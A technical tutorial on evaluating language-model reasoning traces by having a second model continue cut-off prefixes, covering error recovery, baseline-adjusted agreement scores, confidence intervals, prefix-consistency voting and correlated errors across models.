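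The texts also differed. Li and Goyal used raw reasoning traces, which can include false starts and repeated checks. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are not reasoning models, received parts of the clean solution that Qwen3-235B wrote after reasoning. A fifth of a clean solution may already contain the key idea, even if a fifth of a raw trace would contain only early attempts. This difference can't explain the improvement in Qwen3-0.6B, which received raw traces.

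The papers also measure success differently. Bachmann and colleagues looked for a rise in accuracy as the prefix grew, while Li and Goyal emphasised how few problems the models solved even with help. The two findings are compatible. On the problems that all ten models found hard, solve rates rose from 0.9–5.2% with a fifth of the trace to 5.8–14.2% with four-fifths, but were still very low.

Some of this help was only answer leakage. Across each model's own hard problems, 18.6% of the partial traces already contained the correct answer, though the models sometimes rejected it and gave a wrong one. Leakage was a bigger problem in coding. With 80% of the guide's trace, one small model solved 66.0% of its hard problems when it had to answer at once and 60.8% when it could continue reasoning, so its own reasoning did not improve its results.

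These results suggest that a prefix can extend what a completer can solve, but usually not by much. If a completer almost never solves similar problems alone, its failures when given a prefix are weak evidence against the trace.

### Following or repairing a bad prefix

A model's benchmark score is also a poor guide to how it handles misleading text. Li and Goyal tested this with problems that all 15 of their models had solved in eight out of eight attempts. They cut short a model's correct trace, added the words "Wait. Let me think", and inserted part of the same model's reasoning about a different problem. They then had the model continue and measured its recoverability, which is how often it still solved the original problem.

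Recovery ranged from 29.3% for LIMO-32B to 98.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average on the mathematics benchmarks (82.6%) but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% on the same benchmarks. For most models, results changed only slightly when the distracting text came from other models.

The start of the trace was especially important. R1-Qwen-32B recovered 21.0% of the time when the distraction came first and 70.5% of the time when it came after the first fifth of the original trace. Models often begin by restating the question, and keeping that opening paragraph improved average recovery for 12 of the 15 models. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) also found that errors in the first step can greatly reduce accuracy.

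A model that is good at ignoring irrelevant text could still fail to repair an error, such as a wrong subtraction, and carry it forward. The recoverability test inserts text about another problem, which any good completer should abandon, but a faulty prefix in a completion check is usually about the right problem and may look reasonable.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested errors of this second sort. They had each generator rewrite its own trace to include a fatal mistake while keeping the original length and tone. They then gave the corrupted traces to other models, using only questions that those models had answered correctly alone. On arithmetic, the traces led the models to a wrong answer 49% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 27% for Phi4-14B to 63% for Gemma3-12B across completers, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama model went wrong 36% of the time.

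The model that generated the trace made a larger difference. Completers answered incorrectly 15% of the time when given corrupted arithmetic traces from DeepSeek-R1-14B, compared with 77% for those from Phi4-Reasoning. A completer that repairs one generator's errors may therefore follow another's. The prompt probably raised all these rates, because it told the completer to use "the logic provided" and asked only for a final answer. The score counts any wrong answer, so it doesn't show whether the completer followed the planted error or made a different one.

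A larger model is not always a safer choice. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 13 models on five kinds of damaged reasoning and found that larger size protected against many kinds but not all. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that larger models were sometimes more easily distracted by short, irrelevant passages. It also found that models could identify unhelpful reasoning when asked about it, but struggled to recover when the same text appeared in their own reasoning. A model's ability to find the error in a prefix therefore does not reliably predict how it will behave as a completer.

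### Qualifying a completer

A completer's size, family and benchmark scores don't reliably predict how it will behave. Before using it on real traces, the tester should try it on prefixes known to be good and on copies of them with deliberate errors. There is no standard procedure for this, but the experiments above suggest one.

1. Collect problems with known answers that resemble the real ones in subject and difficulty. Use traces from the generator that the completer will be checking, because completers respond differently to different generators.

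2. Run the completer several times on each question with no prefix, and read some of its wrong answers. In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment, Gemma3-12B answered only 50 of 757 science questions correctly alone, while the much smaller Gemma2-2B answered 524. A gap like that suggests a formatting fault rather than a lack of knowledge.

3. Group the problems by how often the completer solves them alone. Ding and colleagues used 25% and 75% as the boundaries between low, medium and high. The middle group is the most useful, because the completer has a realistic chance of finishing but still has room to benefit from the prefix.

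4. Prepare sound prefixes. Have a person or a program check every step, and cut each trace before the answer appears.

5. Make a damaged copy of each prefix by changing one step and carrying the mistake forward to the cut. Then work out what final answer the mistake leads to. In the pen problem, a completer that answers €32 has almost certainly followed the error. Discard any mistake that leads back to the correct answer.

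6. Have someone read the damaged copies. When Aggarwal and colleagues had 1,000 corrupted traces checked, the reviewers agreed unanimously on 925 and judged about a quarter of those incoherent. An incoherent prefix shows how the completer handles nonsense, not how it handles a plausible error.

7. Run the completer on both sets with the same prompt, cut points and settings as the real check. Sort its answers to the damaged prefixes into three groups: followed the error, repaired it, or reached some other answer.

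The damaged set should include several kinds of error, such as arithmetic slips and wrong unit conversions, two of the kinds that Aravindan and Kejriwal tested. Natural errors from the generator's own failed traces are also useful, because planted ones may be easier to spot. Some sound prefixes in different wording help too. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), style changes could impair a model's recovery even without a factual error.

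These invented results show how a tester might compare three completers:

| Completer | Correct with no prefix | Correct from sound prefixes | Followed the error | Repaired the error | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | 25% | 2% | 73% |
| B | 35% | 85% | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| C | 97% | 98% | 8% | 90% | 2% |

Completer A is too weak. It fails on most sound prefixes, so we would learn little about a trace from a mismatch. B is the best choice for testing what a prefix leads to, because sound prefixes greatly improve its results and it usually continues from what is written. However, it will often reach the same wrong answer as the generator.

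C is better at exposing wrong answers because it rarely follows the error. But it also solves nearly every problem without the prefix, so using it is close to asking a second model for an independent answer. That may be useful, but it does little to test whether the trace supports its conclusion.

The sample needs to be large enough to tell the candidate models apart. If a completer follows the error in 70 of 100 damaged prefixes, with one completion per prefix, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points. Extra completions from the same prefixes reduce some of the noise, but they can't replace a wider range of problems.

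If no single model is reliable enough, the tester can use several and look for agreement. Cheng and colleagues simulated this on AIME by stopping at the first prefix from which all the completers gave the same answer. With free continuation, the answers shared by two completers were 9.7 points less accurate than the generators' own answers, and those shared by four were 3.3 points less accurate. Requiring the same shared answer at two consecutive prefixes reduced these losses to 3.0 and 0.7 points.

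A completer's results apply only to the conditions of the trial, so the tester should repeat the trial after changing the generator, prompt or completer, and before moving to a new subject. For example, Mistral-7B agreed with the generators on 97% of the arithmetic problems but only 42% of the science questions.

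## Scoring agreement against a baseline

A completer can often reach the generator's answer from the question alone, so the tester needs to compare how often the models agree when the completer sees a partial trace with how often they agree when it sees only the question.

Suppose the completer runs N times from the prefix at cut point t, and m(t) of those runs match the generator's answer. The scores are:

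- Agreement: A(t) = m(t) / N
- Baseline agreement: A(0), the same share when the completer sees only the question
- Lift: A(t) − A(0)
- Normalised lift: (A(t) − A(0)) / (1 − A(0))

Normalised lift is the rise in agreement divided by the largest possible rise. A value of 1 means every completion from the prefix matches the generator's answer, and 0 means the prefix made no difference to agreement. A negative value means the completer gave the generator's answer less often with the prefix than without it.

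Bachmann and colleagues use the formula for A(t), which they call "stability", but they have the generator complete its own trace. The subtraction comes from research on explanations. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) measured how well a second model predicted a first model's output from the input and an explanation, then subtracted how well it predicted the output from the input alone. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the normalisation. They asked models to predict how another model would answer a question, given its answer to a similar one. Seeing Qwen3-32B's explanation of that earlier answer raised accuracy from 73.2% to 80.5%, which is about 27% of the possible improvement.

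The baseline runs need the same settings as the runs with a prefix. If the completer is allowed to reason freely from the prefix, it should also be allowed to reason freely from the question alone. Bachmann and colleagues subtracted the prefix's length from the output limit, so that a longer total allowance couldn't explain a higher score.

### Easy and multiple-choice questions

Raw agreement is most misleading when the completer can solve the question itself or has few answers to choose from. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the labels a separate classifier would give to text. On several datasets, the models scored above 0.7 with only a task description and the names of the labels.

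The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so always choosing the correct label would have scored 0.5. To score 0.7, the models had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about its behavior. A shared wrong answer is therefore weaker evidence that a trace influenced the completer when there are only a few plausible wrong answers.

Random guessing produces 25% agreement on a question with four options and 50% on one with two. Models may also agree because they favour the same plausible wrong option. The measured baseline includes both effects, so lift needs no separate correction for guessing.

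Pal and colleagues found that agreement on medical calculations rose from 25% to 66%, a lift of 41 points and a normalised lift of 0.55. On their other test, inferring an instruction from examples, agreement ended nearly as high, at 62%, but the baseline was 54%, so the lift was only 8 points and the normalised lift 0.17. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because the medical answers had to match exactly while the instructions were scored for similarity.

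### A worked example

In this invented example, the completer runs 20 times from the question alone and 20 times from each of three prefixes.

| Trace kept | Matches | Agreement | 95% interval for agreement | Lift | Normalised lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 20 | 0.30 | 0.15–0.52 | – | – |
| 25% | 7 of 20 | 0.35 | 0.18–0.57 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 15 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.53–0.89 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
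| 75% | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.76–0.99 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The table uses Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual "plus or minus" margin for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. For an observed proportion p, the interval is:

(p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N)

With p = 0.75, N = 20 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson score interval is (0.846 ± 0.213) / 1.192, or about 0.53 to 0.89.

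The first quarter of the trace made no detectable difference to agreement. Most of the rise in agreement came between the 25% and 50% cuts, so the tester should read that part of the trace first. A single summary, such as the area under the curve of agreement against cut point, would not show where the rise happened.

The lift is less certain than the agreement because the baseline has its own sampling error. Newcombe's method, a standard way to compare two proportions, combines the two Wilson intervals and gives a range of 0.14 to 0.66 for the lift at the 50% cut. The prefix very probably helped this completer, but 20 runs are too few to tell whether it helped a little or a lot.

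### When the baseline is already high

Suppose the completer gives the generator's answer in 19 of 20 runs from the question alone, for a baseline of 0.95. If all 20 completions from the prefix match, the lift is only 0.05, but the normalised lift is 1, the highest possible value. That result is almost no evidence about the trace, because if the completer's true rate is 95% and the prefix has no effect, all 20 completions will match about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

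If only 18 of the 20 completions match, the normalised lift falls to −1, so a difference of two completions can move the score from 1 to −1. Mayne and colleagues warn that the variance grows as the denominator shrinks. The score is undefined when the baseline is exactly 1.

One solution is to set a limit in advance, such as a baseline of 0.8, exclude the questions that exceed it, and report how many there were. The tester should then run a fresh baseline on the remaining questions, because some will have stayed under the limit only through an unlucky first set of runs. Their agreement would tend to rise on a second set even with a useless prefix.

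When combining questions, it is better to average the agreements first and normalise afterwards, as Mayne and colleagues do. For example, if agreement falls from 0.95 to 0.90 on one question and rises from 0.30 to 0.75 on another, the normalised lifts are −1 and 0.64. These average to −0.18, although overall agreement went up. Averaging first gives a rise from 0.625 to 0.825, which is a normalised lift of 0.53.

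### Control prefixes

A positive lift doesn't show that the reasoning in the prefix caused it. The completer may, for example, work more carefully whenever the prompt contains a partial solution. The tester can check for this by replacing the real prefix with a control of about the same length and keeping everything else the same.

| Control prefix | If agreement drops to the baseline or below | If agreement stays as high as with the real prefix |
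|---|---|---|
| Part of a trace about an unrelated question | The lift probably came from the real prefix's content | The lift probably came from the format or another feature of the set-up |
| Part of a trace on the same question that reached a different answer | The lift depends on what this particular trace contains | The completer is solving the problem itself, or the two prefixes share the steps that matter |
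| The real prefix with one planted error | The completer probably used the altered step | The completer repaired the error or didn't need that step |

A model can score lower with an irrelevant prefix than with no prefix. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* found that every kind of unhelpful text lowered accuracy, even filler that imitated the style of reasoning without mentioning the problem. The tester should therefore calculate lift from the question-only baseline, because subtracting the score for an irrelevant prefix would give the trace credit merely for not distracting the model.

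To make the control with a different answer, the tester can resample the generator until its answer changes. The tester should count matches with both answers, because a completer that follows the new prefix should move towards the new answer. The cut must come after the two traces diverge. In the pen example, a trace that uses a price of €4 per pen ends at €324, but its first two steps are the same as in the sound trace, so a cut after step two would make the control identical to the real prefix.

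High agreement after a planted error doesn't prove that the completer ignored the prefix, because it may have noticed the error and corrected it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* altered correct traces from nine models at five points, then had each model continue its own trace eight times. Most models still reached the correct answer in most continuations, even after a wrong step or a false fact, though early changes did more harm. All nine models had already solved these problems, which probably made recovery easier. Reading a few completions can help distinguish repair from ignoring the prefix, because a repair often leaves a visible correction.

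When the lift is large, a further useful control is a prefix that contains only the answer. If it does as well as the real prefix, agreement alone can't show whether the second model followed the reasoning or copied the answer. Poché and colleagues found a similar problem when they hid the label names behind codes to stop models from solving the task directly. "Explanations" that only revealed the codes outscored every real explanation method.

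The other baseline is a prefix from a different model's trace that reaches the same answer. When Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations in this way, the average normalised gain for the Qwen 3 models fell only from 24.8% to 20.8%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on which model wrote the explanation. A similar result in a completion check would not be evidence that the trace is insufficient, because both traces could contain enough to reach the answer.

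### Deciding what counts as a match

The tester should set the matching rule before looking at the results and apply the same rule to the baseline. Exact matching works for whole numbers once the software has removed units and formatting, so that "€36" and "36 euros" count as the same answer. Allowing a numerical tolerance can hide errors. In the earlier arithmetic example, the correct total was 335,306 and the faulty one 335,206, so a tolerance of 1% would treat them as equal.

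Answers that are expressions, chemical names or short phrases usually need a judge model to score them. Iwase and colleagues compared each model's own judgements with those of a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judgements differed on fewer than 4% of correctness labels for two mathematics competitions, but on roughly 9% to 17% for olympiad science questions, partly because the stronger judge recognised more equivalent answers. For answers like these, a person should check a sample of the judge's decisions, especially if the lift is small.

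Some completions will contain no readable answer. This happened in only 0.42% of continuations in Iwase and colleagues' experiments, but it can matter in a small sample. If 15 of 20 completions match and three are unreadable, agreement is 75% when the tester counts the unreadable ones as mismatches and 88% when the tester leaves them out. Counting them as mismatches is more cautious for A(t), but doing so in the baseline can inflate the lift. The tester should report the number of unreadable answers for each condition.

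### How many completions, and how many traces

Twenty completions per cut point are enough to detect a large lift on one trace. With 80 completions, the interval around an agreement of 0.75 narrows to 0.65–0.83, roughly half its width with 20. Bachmann and colleagues used 128 completions per cut point. Small lifts require far more, about 1,400 completions in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 0.30 to 0.35.

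The baseline should have at least as many runs as any single cut, because an error in the baseline shifts the lift at every cut in the same direction.

Extra completions can't replace extra traces, because all the completions from one prefix share its strengths and flaws. A thousand completions from 50 traces are therefore not a thousand independent tests of the generator.

Suppose average agreement is 0.6 and true agreement varies between traces with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 1,000 completions in total, sampling 20 from each of 50 traces would give a 95% margin of error of about 9 points for the average, while sampling 5 from each of 200 traces would reduce it to about 5 points. For assessing the generator, adding traces is usually better than adding completions per trace.

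The confidence interval for an average should also reflect this grouping. A clustered bootstrap draws whole questions at random, with replacement, and keeps all the traces, completions and baseline runs for each one. The tester recalculates the lift, repeats the process at least 1,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Iwase and colleagues resampled whole problems when they analysed how often correct and wrong answers reappeared after a cut.

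### What it costs

If each continuation is as long as the text removed, the number of tokens generated is:

N × L × the sum of (1 − t) over the cuts

Here L is the length of the original trace. Cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% remove 0.75L, 0.5L and 0.25L, a total of 1.5L. With 20 completions at each cut, the completer generates about 30L of text.

Actual continuations can be longer than the text they replace. Iwase and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B continue its own traces on science questions. The original traces averaged 7,813 tokens, and the continuations from the same three cuts averaged 5,906, 4,426 and 2,631 tokens, so 20 from each cut would total about 33 trace lengths instead of 30. Ministral3-14B's continuations from the 75% cut were about twice as long as the text they replaced. A second model may write much more or much less than the generator, so a small trial is the best way to estimate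 how many tokens the check will use.

The baseline adds about 20 trace lengths if the completer's solutions are as long as the generator's. Running the three main controls at the 50% cut adds another 30, for a total of about 80. For a 6,000-token trace, that is 480,000 tokens. Controls can cost more than this estimate, because irrelevant or misleading text made some traces more than 200% longer in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*

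The completer also has to read the prefix for every run, but software that stores the processed prefix can reuse it across completions. A tester can reduce computation further by running the baseline first, dropping questions that the completer nearly always answers the same way as the generator, and trying a single cut at 50% before running the others.

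## Judging whether a recovered answer is correct

A high lift is evidence that a trace leads a second model to the generator's answer, but that answer may still be wrong. Even when agreement is high, a match is evidence of correctness only if the second model reaches the generator's answer more often when that answer is right than when it is wrong.

Researchers have measured this difference for models that finish their own traces, but the evidence is indirect and less encouraging when a second model finishes the trace.

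### Ordinary majority voting

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, is the simplest way to use agreement as a guide to correctness, and it doesn't require cutting a trace. A model answers the same question many times, and the tester takes the most common answer. This works when the model's mistakes lead to different answers while its correct attempts reach the same one. It fails when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, and more samples don't help.

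Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how well the size of the majority among repeated answers predicts whether the majority answer is correct. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from the 2025 GPT-4.1 models, using questions from AIME and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The rank correlation was positive but weak, between 0.20 and 0.59.

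The largest model, GPT-4.1, was the most consistent on GPQA but slightly less accurate than the next-largest model. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so the 48% figure may not apply to them, but they can still repeat the same error in every sample.

### Prefix consistency

Iwase and colleagues cut each trace after 75% of its tokens and have the same model continue it once to a new answer. If the new answer matches the original, they give that answer more weight in the vote. They call this signal prefix consistency.

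Five reasoning models attempted 100 olympiad-level science problems (FrontierScience-Olympiad) and the 30 to 33 problems in each of three mathematics competitions, HMMT, AIME and Brumo. Each model wrote 128 traces per problem, except Ministral3-14B, which wrote 64.

The results depend on two reproduction rates:

- **r_C** is the share of traces with a correct answer whose continuation reaches that answer again.
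- **r_W** is the share of traces with a wrong answer whose continuation reaches the same wrong answer again. A different wrong answer doesn't count.

They are agreement rates, calculated separately for right and wrong answers. The table gives r_C first and r_W second, as percentages.

| Model | FrontierScience | HMMT | AIME | Brumo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 / 22.3 | 87.8 / 48.1 | 95.5 / 61.7 | 83.8 / 56.7 |
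| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.4 / 14.0 | 78.3 / 29.7 | 87.8 / 42.6 | 82.8 / 39.0 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 50.9 / 24.7 | 80.0 / 40.4 | 74.7 / 38.2 | 75.6 / 15.3 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 45.0 / 37.5 | 79.3 / 49.6 | 69.5 / 43.2 | 81.2 / 54.7 |
| Ministral3-14B | 56.4 / 26.0 | 74.5 / 32.0 | 77.3 / 26.1 | 76.2 / 24.4 |

The models reproduced right answers more often than wrong ones in all 20 settings. The share of right answers reproduced (r_C) ranged from 45.0% to 95.5%, and the share of wrong answers reproduced (r_W) ranged from 14.0% to 61.7%. A high r_C alone doesn't make a match informative. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest r_C on AIME, but it also reproduced 61.7% of its wrong answers there. Nemotron3-30B had a lower r_C on Brumo, but the gap between its two rates was nearly twice as large.

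Iwase and colleagues don't claim to know why right answers are more stable. In their examples, continuing a correct trace usually recovers the same argument, while continuing a faulty one produces similar faulty reasoning and may lead to a different wrong answer. A prefix this long will often state an answer already, which probably raises both rates.

The gap also depends on how hard the problem is, because r_C rises steeply with the model's success rate on it while r_W hardly changes. The signal is weaker on the hardest problems, where a tester needs it most, but r_C stayed above r_W even on problems the models usually got wrong.

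### How well the signal separates right from wrong

Iwase and colleagues measure each signal by its AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect trace for the same problem, with a tie counting as half. A useless signal gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

With one continuation, a trace either reproduces its answer or doesn't, so AUROC follows directly from the two rates. The right trace wins outright with probability r_C(1 − r_W). The traces tie when both reproduce their answers or neither does. Adding half the ties gives:

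AUROC = r_C(1 − r_W) + ½[r_C r_W + (1 − r_C)(1 − r_W)] = (1 + r_C − r_W) / 2

Prefix consistency scored between 0.537, for Nemotron2-9B on FrontierScience, and 0.801, for Nemotron3-30B on Brumo. It had the best score in 15 of the 20 settings. The alternatives used the model's token probabilities or asked the model to rate its own confidence. For Ministral3-14B, three of the alternatives scored below 0.5 on every benchmark, so they tended to rank wrong traces above right ones.

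The five losses came from two models. For GPT-OSS-120B, a signal based on the model's confidence in the last part of its trace beat prefix consistency on HMMT and AIME. For Nemotron2-9B, the probability the model assigned to its own answer being true beat prefix consistency on every benchmark except HMMT. The choice of judge didn't explain these losses. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the answers in 12 of the settings, prefix consistency still led in the same nine and trailed in the same three.

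A typical score was about 0.7. That is useful for weighting many votes, but too weak to certify a single answer.

### Weighting the votes

In the weighted vote, an answer that appears in both the original trace and its continuation gets a weight of 1. An answer that appears in only one gets a smaller weight, which is (1/2)³, or 1/8, under the cubic rule that Iwase and colleagues use for their main results.

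Here is an invented set of votes on the pen problem, where the right answer is €36:

| Trace | Original answer | Answer after the cut | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €36 | €36 | 1 for €36 |
| 2 | €36 | €36 | 1 for €36 |
| 3 | €32 | €32 | 1 for €32 |
| 4 | €32 | €45 | 1/8 for each |
| 5 | €32 | €324 | 1/8 for each |

Ordinary voting on the original answers picks €32 by three votes to two. Weighted voting picks €36 by 2 votes to 1.25, because only one of the three wrong traces reproduced its answer.

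Continuations take extra tokens, so Iwase and colleagues compared the methods at equal token counts. They set a target accuracy 99% of the way from the accuracy of a single answer to the level where ordinary voting stops improving. Ordinary voting needed a median of 4.6 times as many tokens as the weighted vote to reach it, and up to 21 times as many.

These figures make the gain in accuracy look larger than it is. GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience had one of the two largest savings, but most of that saving came from the last half percentage point of accuracy. Ordinary voting was already 49.3% accurate with 250,000 tokens per problem, but needed 2.5 million to reach the target of about 49.8%. For a target 90% of the way up, the weighted vote still needed only about half as many tokens as ordinary voting.

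The benefit was larger for Ministral3-14B on AIME. With a million tokens per problem, ordinary voting got 53.5% right and a weighted vote using the square instead of the cube got 59.5%.

In some settings the method didn't help:

- Nemotron3-30B already solved 90.2% of AIME problems with one answer, and ordinary voting raised this to 96.7%. The squared version of the weighted vote needed 1.44 times as many tokens as ordinary voting to reach the target. A simpler method, which stops sampling once one answer is clearly ahead, needed only about a fifth as many.
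- Nemotron2-9B had a gap of only 7.4 points between r_C and r_W on FrontierScience. With a million tokens, the weighted vote was 19.9% accurate and ordinary voting 20.3%.
- On Brumo, Nemotron2-9B had a reasonable gap of 26.6 points, but ordinary voting reached its target quickly and the weighted vote needed 1.34 times as many tokens.

The method therefore needs a clear difference between the two rates and enough room for voting to improve on a single answer.

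### When a minority answer can win

Iwase and colleagues prove that weighted voting can find the right answer even when most traces are wrong. The proof is simplest when a question has only two possible answers. Let p be the share of original traces that are right. Each trace and its continuation then form one of four pairs:

| Original | Continuation | Share of pairs | Effect on the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
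| Right | Right | p × r_C | Favours the right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − p) × r_W | Favours the wrong answer |
| Right | Wrong | p × (1 − r_C) | None |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − p) × (1 − r_W) | None |

The last two kinds of pair have no effect because they give each answer the same weight. With enough samples, the right answer wins when:

p × r_C > (1 − p) × r_W

Rearranging gives:

p > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

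Ordinary voting needs p to be above one half. The weighted vote works at a lower p whenever r_C is greater than r_W. For GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience, the threshold is 22.3 / (66.0 + 22.3), or about 25%. If 30% of traces are right, 19.8% of all pairs reproduce the right answer and 15.6% reproduce the wrong one, so the weighted vote selects the right answer.

The 25% threshold shouldn't be taken literally, because FrontierScience problems have many possible answers. If there were only two, every continuation that didn't reproduce a wrong answer would have to give the right one. If 34% of the original answers were right, these rates would then make about 74% of the continuations right. In the experiment, continuations were about as accurate as the original traces in most settings, so many continuations of wrong traces must have reached a different wrong answer.

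When a problem has many possible answers and only reproduced answers count, the right answer wins if its share of the traces multiplied by its reproduction rate exceeds the same product for each wrong answer. Iwase and colleagues checked this condition on problems where a model had produced at least one right and one wrong trace. On FrontierScience, it held on 64% of these problems for GPT-OSS-120B and 36% for Nemotron2-9B. On AIME, it held on all of them for GPT-OSS-120B.

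### Turning a match into a probability

A tester with only one trace can use the same rates to estimate the chance that its answer is right. Bayes' rule combines them with the prior, which is the chance of a right answer before the test:

P(right | reproduced) = p × r_C / [p × r_C + (1 − p) × r_W]

P(right | not reproduced) = p × (1 − r_C) / [p × (1 − r_C) + (1 − p) × (1 − r_W)]

GPT-OSS-120B answers about 34% of FrontierScience problems correctly with one attempt. An answer has about a 60% chance of being right if it is reproduced, and about an 18% chance if it is not. The other two rows show how much the result depends on the model and benchmark.

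| Setting | Before the test | If reproduced | If not reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience | 33.8% | 60% | 18% |
| Nemotron2-9B, FrontierScience | 12.0% | 14% | 11% |
| Nemotron3-30B, Brumo | 81.6% | 96% | 56% |

The test is almost useless for Nemotron2-9B. For Nemotron3-30B, a match gives some reason to trust the answer, but an answer that fails the test is still more likely to be right than wrong.

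These probabilities are only illustrative, because the priors and the reproduction rates come from different sets of traces. The 34% covers all 100 FrontierScience problems, while the reproduction rates cover only the 73 on which GPT-OSS-120B gave both right and wrong answers. The calculation therefore leaves out problems the model always got wrong, where a reproduced answer is always wrong.

The rates also give each problem equal weight, however many right or wrong traces it has. Most right traces come from easier problems, where r_C is higher, so the rate for a randomly chosen right trace is probably above 66.0%. Even a correct average could mislead on a particular problem, because if the model nearly always makes the same mistake on it, a reproduced answer is weak evidence that it is correct.

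### Earlier cuts make a match more informative

Iwase and colleagues also tried cutting the traces earlier with GPT-OSS-20B. A match multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio r_C / r_W.

| Benchmark | Trace kept | r_C | r_W | r_C / r_W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 75% | 87.8% | 42.6% | 2.1 |
| AIME | 50% | 78.6% | 28.6% | 2.7 |
| AIME | 25% | 73.0% | 17.1% | 4.3 |
| FrontierScience | 75% | 55.4% | 14.0% | 4.0 |
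| FrontierScience | 50% | 48.1% | 8.6% | 5.6 |
| FrontierScience | 25% | 45.0% | 5.9% | 7.6 |

When the model saw less of the trace, it reproduced fewer right and wrong answers, but the rate for wrong answers fell proportionally faster. The ratio of the right-answer rate to the wrong-answer rate also rose on HMMT and Brumo. A match from a shorter part of the trace is therefore stronger evidence that the answer is correct. A mismatch is weaker evidence of an error when the model sees less of the trace, because it also misses more right answers.

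The earlier the trace is cut, the more the continuation resembles a fresh attempt at the question, as in majority voting. A match from an early cut may therefore be good evidence about the answer but provide little information about the trace.

### Sharing a trace between different models

The experiments so far use one model throughout. When Pal and colleagues shared whole traces among five models, agreement on medical calculations rose from 25% to as much as 66%. Average accuracy rose much less, from 29% with no reasoning text to at most 41% with any kind of shared trace. Two models can agree on a right answer only when both are right, so at least 25 of the 66 points, more than a third of all the matches, must have been agreement on the same wrong answer.

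Some traces made capable models less accurate. GPT-OSS-20B solved 45% of the questions with no reasoning text but only 24% with traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model. A tester who treated agreement between the two models as a sign of correctness would have trusted traces that led the stronger model to wrong answers.

Training can also increase agreement without improving correctness. Pal and colleagues trained two small models on this task with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They then gave each model's traces to the same five models:

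| Model that wrote the traces | Its own accuracy | Agreement among the five readers | Accuracy of the five readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before | 11% | 11% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, after | 18% | 39% | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 12% | 25% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after | 45% | 46% | 44% |

Agreement and accuracy rose together for the Llama model. For the DeepSeek model, agreement more than tripled while the readers' accuracy stayed flat, so its traces had become better at leading other models to the same answer but no better at leading them to the correct one.

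People's ratings of traces may also follow agreement between models more closely than accuracy. This was true when fifteen computer science and healthcare researchers rated four kinds of trace, but four kinds are too few to establish a general pattern.

### How often models make the same mistake

Two models can also give the same wrong answer without sharing a trace. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions both had answered incorrectly. They used two large collections of multiple-choice answers.

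| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more mistakes. Accurate models also shared more mistakes with one another, even when their companies and designs differed. Choosing a completer from another family therefore reduces shared mistakes but doesn't eliminate them, and replacing both models with more accurate ones may increase the overlap in the mistakes that remain.

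Later studies also found substantial overlap in models' wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Ding found that GPT and Claude models shared wrong answers on GPQA more often than chance would predict, at least among the smaller models tested.

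Models' errors also overlap outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These are correlations between numerical errors, so they can't be converted into a rate of identical wrong answers.

Almost every model tends to choose certain wrong options, while other shared mistakes are specific to a pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates the two by using other models' mistakes on the same questions to estimate how often a pair would be expected to share wrong answers. If the pair shares more than that, a tester can reduce the excess by choosing a different completer, but this won't help much with mistakes that nearly every model makes.

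### What shared mistakes mean for a second-model check

Shared mistakes raise r_W even when the completer has seen none of the trace. A faulty prefix can raise it further by leading the completer to an error it would not have made alone.

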